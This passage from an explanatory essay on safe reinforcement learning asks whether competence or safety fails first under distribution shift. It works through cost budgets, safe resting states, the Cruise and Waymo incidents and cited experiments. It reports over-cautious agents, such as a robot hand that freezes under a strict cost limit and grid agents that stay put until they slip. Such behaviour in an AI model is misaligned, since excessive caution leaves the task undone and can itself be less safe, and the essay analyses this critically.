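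Training can produce the same inaction. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained a simulated robot hand to turn a pen to a given orientation. Dropping the pen had a cost of 1. They used CPO, one of the algorithms from the diabetes experiment, with several limits on the average cost per episode. Under tighter limits, the hand dropped the pen less often but was worse at the task. With a limit of 0.01, or one drop per hundred episodes, it learned nothing about the task and settled into a motionless position.

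The researchers attribute this to early experience. An untrained hand drops the pen constantly, and heavy penalties at that stage teach it to avoid whole regions of behaviour, including those it needs to succeed. A DQN agent playing a version of the island game behaved similarly, moving back and forth between two or three cells near its starting point until time ran out. When the researchers told the agent how far each cell was from the water, it explored more and learned to reach the goal. They also trained the hand to estimate the number of steps to a likely drop. With a cost limit of 0.1, this improved both competence and safety, raising CPO's average score from 4,154 to 7,176 and cutting the drops during training from 6,667 to 4,797.

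Neither the motionless hand nor the pacing agent had faced a distribution shift. If the motionless hand were tested with a heavier pen, it would probably still do nothing and might keep its excellent safety record. That would be because it already couldn't do the task before the shift, but someone who saw only the safety figures could conclude that its constraint had survived the change.

### When standing still is dangerous

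*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) shows that excessive caution can also make an agent less safe. The researchers trained agents to cross a narrow, slippery bridge on a 20 by 20 grid. At each step an agent could move in one of four directions or stay put, but it had a 4 per cent chance of slipping in another direction. It estimated the risk of each action over the next two steps, allowing for its uncertainty about how slippery the ground was. If every action exceeded the risk limit, it entered a "safety mode" and chose the action with the lowest estimated risk.

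| Initial knowledge of the ground | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossed the bridge | Entered an unsafe cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 500 | 404.3 (81%) | 54.2 (11%) |
| None | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 (34%) | 417.9 (28%) |
| Some | 1% | 500 | 384.6 (77%) | 0.5 (0.1%) |
| Some, with diagonal moves allowed | 1% | 500 | 17.6 (4%) | 14.5 (3%) |

The figures are averages over ten agents. For agents with no initial knowledge, the stricter limit reduced both competence and safety. Every action initially looked too risky to them, so they entered safety mode near the first hazard and picked an action at random. If an agent stayed where it was and nothing bad happened, staying became the action with the lowest estimated risk. The agent then chose to stay on every later visit, leaving the cell only when it slipped. It learned little about the other actions, which might have taken it further from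 danger.

Agents with some initial knowledge did very well under the same limit, as long as they could not move diagonally. When they could move diagonally, about 94 per cent of episodes were safe failures, in which the agent ended neither across the bridge nor in an unsafe cell. The rest ended in an unsafe cell almost as often as on the far side.

Staying put on the bridge was unsafe because the agent could slip into a neighbouring cell. If a cell has one unsafe neighbour, the chance of slipping into it is 1 per cent per step. An agent that tried to stay there for 100 steps, returning at once after any harmless slip, would have at least a $1-0.99^{100}$ chance, or about 63 per cent, of entering the unsafe cell.

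### Where can a machine safely come to rest?

A safe resting state is a state that the system can hold indefinitely without breaking its safety constraint. In the notation of the CMDP, a state $s$ qualifies if there is a way of holding it, $h$, such that

$$\Pr_{h}\big(c(s_t,a_t)=0\ \text{for all}\ t\ge 0\mid s_0=s\big)=1.$$

No real machine meets this standard perfectly, so the risk depends on how long the machine must wait for help. If a stopped robot has a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident each minute, the risk is 1 per cent over ten minutes but 76 per cent over a day. The machine must also be able to reach its resting state. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 75 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

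A factory arm comes closest to the ideal because it can hold its position for weeks if its brakes lock when the power fails. But the definition applies to the whole situation, including whatever the arm is touching. An arm that stops while pressing someone against a table keeps pressing, and one that stops while holding a pan over a flame may start a fire. In those cases, the safe response is to move away before stopping.

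A drone uses energy to hover, so with ten minutes of battery left, hovering can delay landing by at most ten minutes. To land, the drone has to find a clear place and descend while it may already be uncertain about what its cameras show. It must therefore still be able to land safely under the same distribution shift that triggered the fallback.

A standing humanoid also needs continuous control. Like a walking robot, it can topple in an emergency stop, and freezing its joints leaves it unable to respond to a push. It can rest safely once it kneels, sits or lies down. Until then, its safety depends on its competence at balancing, so it cannot safely stop acting when it is uncertain.

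A car can hold its position with its brakes, but other drivers determine whether that is safe. A car parked off the road is in a resting state, unlike one stopped in a fast lane at night, even if the stopped car never moves again and its cost function counts only the collisions it causes. In slow city traffic, stopping in a lane is often the best immediate choice, but it may block an ambulance. Engineers of automated vehicles use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable stopped state that the vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip.

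A wrong choice of that condition injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. In the recall notice it filed with the US road-safety regulator that November, Cruise said its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Moving out of traffic can be the safer response to a side impact, but in this crash the car should have stayed where it was.

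The Cruise car detected that something was wrong and began a fallback manoeuvre, but it chose the wrong one because it had misjudged the situation. A simpler rule, to stay still after any collision, would have prevented the dragging. But that rule would create another danger by leaving cars stopped in moving traffic after minor bumps.

The opposite problem arose during a large power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. Waymo says its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that requests piled up, and the delayed replies added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo suspended its service in the city.

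Each request was reasonable for a single car in doubt, but the shift affected the whole fleet at once. If remote workers could answer 40 requests a minute and 60 arrived (invented figures), the queue would grow by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars would be waiting, and the last would have to wait seven and a half minutes for an answer. A test with one car and one attentive supervisor would never reveal this delay. Waymo said it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

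## Which settings favour each order of failure?

Whether competence or safety fails first depends on how far each can decline before it crosses its threshold, and on how fast the shift in conditions uses up that room. An agent trained to maximise reward within a cost budget tends to end up close to the budget, so a shift that raises costs often pushes it over while it keeps working. A shift that weakens the agent tends to make it fail at the task while staying within the budget. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports both effects in the same simulated robots. Some small errors in the robots' observations made them exceed their cost limits without lowering their reward, while other errors of the same size lowered the reward without breaking the limits.

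### A margin and a rate of loss

Let the task margin $m_{\text{task}}$ be the amount of success an agent can lose before it drops below the acceptable floor. Let the safety margin $m_{\text{safe}}$ be the rise in violations it can absorb before it exceeds its budget. If each unit of shift uses up $k_{\text{task}}$ of the task margin and $k_{\text{safe}}$ of the safety margin, the two thresholds are

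$$\delta_{\text{task}}=\frac{m_{\text{task}}}{k_{\text{task}}},\qquad \delta_{\text{safe}}=\frac{m_{\text{safe}}}{k_{\text{safe}}}.$$

Competence fails first if its ratio is the smaller.

Suppose a delivery robot must complete at least 80 per cent of its runs and may break a safety constraint in at most 5 per cent. Under normal conditions it completes 98 per cent and breaks a constraint in 1 per cent, so its task margin is 18 percentage points and its safety margin is 4. Each 1 per cent loss of friction lowers its success rate by 0.6 points and raises its violation rate by 0.2 points. Safety therefore reaches its limit at a friction loss of 20 per cent, and competence at 30 per cent. Safety fails first, although it declines only a third as fast, because its margin was much smaller at the start. The asymmetry claim is true of this robot, but its safety is not fragile in the sense of changing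 quickly.

In practice, the rates at which competence and safety decline are seldom constant, and they differ between kinds of shift. A rate can even be negative, as when a new layout makes a task easier.

The size of the margin also depends on how the designers measure harm. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes a policy with a harm limit of 25 per episode. The policy causes no harm in 90 episodes out of 100 and a harm of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average harm is 10, which seems to leave a margin of 15. If a shift doubled the number of bad episodes, the average would rise to 20 and the policy would still meet the constraint, although one episode in five would cause four times the harm limit. A designer who allowed only 5 per cent of episodes to exceed the limit would have found the policy unsafe before any shift.

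### Why a binding budget leaves little safety margin

A cost budget is binding if the highest-reward behaviour would exceed it. Fan, Zhu and colleagues prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the best policy within a binding budget uses all of it. Their proof mixes policies and covers problems with a finite number of states and actions.

Suppose the budget is 5, and someone proposes a careful policy with a cost of 3 and a reward of 80 as the best one within it. A reckless policy costs 23 and earns 100. Mixing 90 per cent of the careful behaviour with 10 per cent of the reckless gives

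$$0.9\times3+0.1\times23=5\quad\text{in cost},\qquad 0.9\times80+0.1\times100=82\quad\text{in reward}.$$

The mixture stays within the budget and earns more, so the careful policy was not the best. By the same argument, no other policy that leaves part of the budget unused can be the best.

The best policy therefore has a safety margin of zero. If its users tolerate any loss of reward, safety fails first under every shift that raises costs, however small $k_{\text{safe}}$ is.

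Trained agents rarely reach this optimum. Liu and colleagues tested six ordinary agents with a cost limit of 5, and the agents' average costs in undisturbed conditions ranged from 0 to 4.6. The boundary-seeking paper also notes that standard methods often stop short of the limit. When a policy's cost is below the limit, the paper's method raises it to the limit. On a standard navigation task, this method earned more reward than the methods it was compared with and stayed closer to the limit. Much of ordinary agents' safety margin is thus a by-product of imperfect training, and better optimization would remove it.

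Pessimistic training leaves a margin on purpose. The penalty that As and colleagues place on disagreement between simulators is one example. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalize actions about which the agent's learned model of the world has little data. In their simplest version, the penalty for an action is $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried it in that state and $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution. An action tried 4 times has a penalty of $\kappa/2$, and one tried 100 times has a penalty of $\kappa/10$. If $U(\pi)$ is the expected total of $1/\sqrt{n}$ over an episode, training requires

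$$\hat C(\pi)+\kappa\,U(\pi)\le d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d-\hat C(\pi)\ge\kappa\,U(\pi),$$

where $\hat C$ is the cost that the model predicts. With a budget of 5 and a total penalty of 2, the predicted cost can be at most 3. The spare 2 has to cover the model's errors about the training environment first, and only what remains protects against a later shift.

Ma and colleagues adjust $\kappa$ after every episode, raising it when the real cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. In 100 small random grid worlds, no policy trained this way broke its constraint at any stage of learning. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with a speed limit, the agent finished training with a cost of 144 against a limit of 152, leaving only about 5 per cent of the budget unused. As the model improves, the adjustment reduces the safety margin to allow better task performance, which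 makes sense if conditions stay the same but leaves little protection if they change. Keeping the agent pessimistic by fixing $\kappa$ at a high value preserves more of the safety margin, but partly by reducing the task margin, and at the highest value that Ma and colleagues tried, the agents often learned nothing about the task.

### What an upper bound leaves open

Several papers prove that violations cannot rise faster than a certain rate as the shift grows. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), the bound is

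$$\Pr(\text{violation})\le\alpha+L\,\delta.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability of a violation before the shift, $\delta$ is the size of the shift, and $L$ describes how sensitive safety is to the conditions. The result requires that the dynamics and the cost vary smoothly with the conditions.

The bound is only an upper limit on the rate at each shift, so it does not predict that safety declines steadily as the shift grows. With $\alpha=0.01$, $L=0.005$ and a budget of 0.05, it guarantees safety up to a shift of 8. Beyond that, the true rate may exceed the budget immediately, at a shift of 60, or never. A similar argument can give a lower bound on the success rate, which might guarantee competence up to a shift of 15. One robot with these guarantees might lose safety at 20 and competence at 30, while another might lose safety at 60 and competence at 30. The guarantees give only the minimum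 shift that each ability must withstand, so comparing them does not show which fails first.

The mathematics does not single out safety either. Ma and colleagues obtained their own bound on cost by adapting an earlier result about reward.

Such bounds can also be very loose. Liu and colleagues prove that one false observation can raise the expected future cost by at most

$$2L\epsilon\left(p\,C_m+\frac{\gamma\,C_m}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

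where $\epsilon$ is the size of the error, $L$ is now the sensitivity of the policy's actions to its observations, $p$ is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state at the next step, and $C_m$ is the largest cost per step. Their discount factor was 0.995. If $C_m$ is 1 and $L\epsilon$ is 0.05 (an invented figure), the bound allows one false reading to add about 20 to the cost, which is four times their limit. An actual false reading might add nothing.

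### One robot under two shifts

The kind of shift can reverse the order of failure, as a simple robot shows. Its task is to climb a 10° ramp to an upper floor, and its safety constraint is not to touch a wall there. At the top of the ramp, it drives over level ground at 2 metres per second and starts to brake 0.40 metres before the wall. All its wheels are powered, and its brakes are separate from its motor.

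At speed $v$ and friction coefficient $\mu$, the robot's stopping distance is

$$s=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared. On the dry floor, with $\mu=0.8$, the robot stops in 0.25 metres and has 0.15 to spare. It hits the wall if the coefficient falls below about 0.51.

The climb needs a force of $\sin10°$, or 0.17, times the robot's weight. The motor can supply 0.25 times the weight, and the wheels grip well enough if the coefficient of friction is above $\tan10°$, or about 0.18. A wet floor has a coefficient of 0.4, so the robot completes the climb. It then brakes too late and hits the wall at 0.93 metres per second, which makes the run an unsafe success.

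If the floor stays dry but the motor loses 40 per cent of its power, the force it can supply drops to 0.15 of the robot's weight. The robot then stalls on the ramp and never gets near the wall. This is a safe failure if the brakes hold, but if the robot rolls back into someone, competence and safety have both failed.

| What the shift reduces | Climb fails after a loss of | Robot hits the wall after a loss of | Fails first |
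|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 78% | 36% | Safety |
| Motor force | 31% | Never | Competence |

A loss of competence can also hide a safety problem. A robot with a weak motor may stall before it reaches the wall, so it has no collisions on a wet floor until someone repairs the motor.

The friction result also depends on the robot's speed. An agent that learned to cross the dry floor as fast as possible without touching the wall would drive at about 2.5 metres per second and stop exactly at the wall, so any loss of friction would cause a collision. At 1.2 metres per second, the climb and the braking fail at almost the same friction. At 1 metre per second, the robot would hit the wall only if the coefficient of friction fell below 0.13, but by then it could no longer climb the ramp, so competence fails first. A designer can therefore change the order of failure by changing one speed setting,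 without training the robot further on ramps or walls.

### When robots observe the wrong thing

Liu and colleagues altered only the observations that the policies received, not the simulated robots or their surroundings. They changed each number in an observation by at most 0.05 for a car and 0.025 for a drone or a four-legged "ant". In the Run tasks, the robots earned reward for moving forward quickly and incurred a cost on every step in which they broke a speed limit or crossed a side boundary. In the Circle tasks, they earned reward for moving around a circle but had to stay in a zone narrower than the circle.

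Some errors were random. For others, a program searched the permitted range for the false reading that would lead the policy to the action with the highest estimated reward, the highest estimated cost or the lowest estimated reward. Raising the reward can also make a policy unsafe. Under a binding budget, any policy that gets more reward than the best safe policy must break the limit, because the best safe policy already has the highest reward possible within it.

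The table gives the average reward and cost of agents trained without any protection against such errors. The cost limit was 5.

| Task | No errors | Random errors | Reward-raising errors | Reward-lowering errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561, 0.2 | 553, 16.7 | 625, 184.1 | 497, 0.0 |
| Drone, Run | 346, 0.0 | 347, 20.5 | 359, 78.8 | 265, 0.0 |
| Ant, Run | 703, 1.3 | 700, 2.2 | 714, 120.7 | 498, 0.0 |
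| Car, Circle | 447, 1.3 | 404, 29.6 | 296, 89.2 | Not reported |
| Drone, Circle | 707, 4.6 | 659, 14.3 | 122, 20.0 | Not reported |
| Ant, Circle | 187, 4.5 | 184, 4.9 | 232, 80.6 | 68, 1.2 |

Errors chosen to raise reward broke the limit in all six tasks. In four of them, reward also rose, as the asymmetry claim predicts. In the Run task, the car's cost over 200-step episodes was 184, with a standard deviation of only 0.5, so practically every run must have been an unsafe success. Reward fell in the two remaining tasks, by 83 per cent for the drone. The program chose the errors using learned estimates of future reward, which may have been wrong in those two tasks.

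Reward-lowering errors had the opposite effect in all four tasks for which Liu and colleagues report them. Reward fell by about a tenth to more than half, while every average cost stayed within the limit. The networks and the maximum error size were the same, so only the direction of the errors can explain the difference.

Errors chosen by a search are worst cases, so they show how small an error can break a constraint, but not how often a real sensor would make such an error. The random errors are closer to ordinary sensor noise, and they are better evidence for the asymmetry claim because nobody chose them to cause harm. They broke the cost limit in four of the six tasks, while the reward never fell by as much as 10 per cent.

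However, the design of the Run tasks makes this order likely. The robot earns reward for moving fast and incurs cost for exceeding a speed limit, so an error that speeds it up raises both. The harm is also mild, since speeding doesn't mean the robot has hit anything.

Timing also mattered, as errors limited to the riskiest states did less damage to competence and more to safety than errors at every step. One kind of error changed the policy's actions as much as possible. When it affected every step, the car's reward in the Circle task fell from 447 to 181, but its average cost stayed just within the limit at 4.9. When it affected only the riskiest tenth of states, the reward fell only to 407, but the cost rose to 21.9. Liu and colleagues suggest that constant disruption can keep an agent away from dangerous places because it no longer performs the task well enough to reach them.

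Other training algorithms had the same weakness. With FOCOPS, one of the algorithms from the diabetes experiment, reward-raising errors increased the car's reward in the Circle task from 304 to 383 and its cost from 0 to 48.9. The ordinary agent in the table lost reward on that task, so the order of failure can depend on the algorithm as well as on the task and the errors.

Training on false observations restored much of the safety margin. Agents trained against reward-raising errors stayed within the safety limit under those errors in five of the six tasks, but in undisturbed conditions they earned 11 to 49 per cent less reward than the ordinary agents.

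Later work broadly agrees. In *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), errors chosen to raise cost increased both the cost and the reward of an unprotected agent in all four tasks. This is weak confirmation, because three of the paper's cost figures exactly match figures that Liu and colleagues report for different tasks or agents. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) found that training on false observations protected robot controllers inconsistently.

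### Six conditions and the order each predicts

A variable that affects both competence and safety predicts joint failure only if the task and the constraint require similar values of it. Blood sugar meets this condition because competence and safety both require it to stay near the same target. Speed in the Run tasks does not, because higher speeds earned more reward but the safety limit required lower ones.

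An agent can also avoid doing harm because it lacks skill, as the tree-felling agents did when they were too slow to destroy the forest. Ma and colleagues found the same with the HalfCheetah runner. After 100,000 training steps, agents trained with three comparison algorithms had never broken the speed limit, because they had not yet learned to run. After a million steps, they had broken it in 108 to 378 of 1,000 episodes.

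Lack of skill did not prevent violations in a racing game in which the car must never skid. One algorithm never learned to drive, but its car still skidded in about 101 of its first 200 episodes. These agents were early in training and had not lost their skills to a shift, so they are only a rough guide to what a shift would do. In Liu and colleagues' Run task, one ant earned only 114 points, compared with 703 for the ordinary one, but its cost was still 6.6, above the limit of 5. This is harder to explain, because breaking a speed limit would seem to require speed. The ant may instead have crossed a side boundary, which it could do slowly.

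An agent that detects unfamiliar conditions should give up the task before it becomes unsafe. Tomashevskiy tested a system that forecasts how much traffic conditions will change and blocks riskier actions if the change is larger than those the agent has recovered from before. In a simulated motorway merge, the system reduced the share of steps with a violation in the 1,000 steps after a change from 6.9 to 4.4 per cent. Traffic changed on about half of all steps, so each of these periods contained hundreds of changes. The figures are therefore closer to general violation rates than to measures of recovery. The paper does not fully analyse task performance, so it is unclear how much competence the agent gave up.

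Detecting violations does not always change what the agent does, either. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a cost budget of zero. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The agent's model has not been trained on any examples of the harm, so it predicts no cost for either action. Real violations keep raising the weight that training puts on cost, but this has no effect because the weight is multiplied by a predicted cost of zero. The agent therefore keeps choosing the unsafe action, which has the higher reward.

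The table gives the order of failure to expect when each condition applies on its own, but most real settings combine several. For example, a robot with a binding budget may also have a safe resting state, and these two conditions favour opposite orders. Whether competence or safety fails first then depends on the robot's margin for each and how quickly the particular shift erodes it.

| Condition | Predicted order | A finding that fits | A finding that does not |
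|---|---|---|---|
| Task and safety depend on a shared variable | Both together | Seven of Kwon and colleagues' eight algorithms missed both blood-sugar targets on new patients | In Liu and colleagues' Run tasks, both depended on speed, but reward-raising errors broke only the cost limit |
| The cost budget is binding | Safety first | Random errors raised the Run car's cost to more than three times its limit and cut its reward by less than 2% | Under reward-raising errors, the Circle drone broke its limit and also lost 83% of its reward |
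| The shift acts mainly in one direction | Safety first if it raises cost, competence first if it reduces ability | Reward-lowering errors left every average cost within the limit | Errors chosen to raise the Circle car's cost also cut its reward by 44% |
| Doing harm takes skill | Competence first | Ma and colleagues' comparison agents kept to the speed limit until they learned to run | An ant that had barely learned the Run task still exceeded its cost limit |
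| The agent detects unfamiliar conditions | Competence first | Kang and colleagues' score-predicting agent abstained more often as images became less familiar | In the two-action example, measured violations do not make the policy safe |
| The agent has a safe resting state | Competence first | With its second network off, Kumar and colleagues' overloaded quadruped stopped advancing but rarely fell | Robot arms can hold still, but those in *SafeVLA-Bench* broke a limit in more than half of their failed runs |
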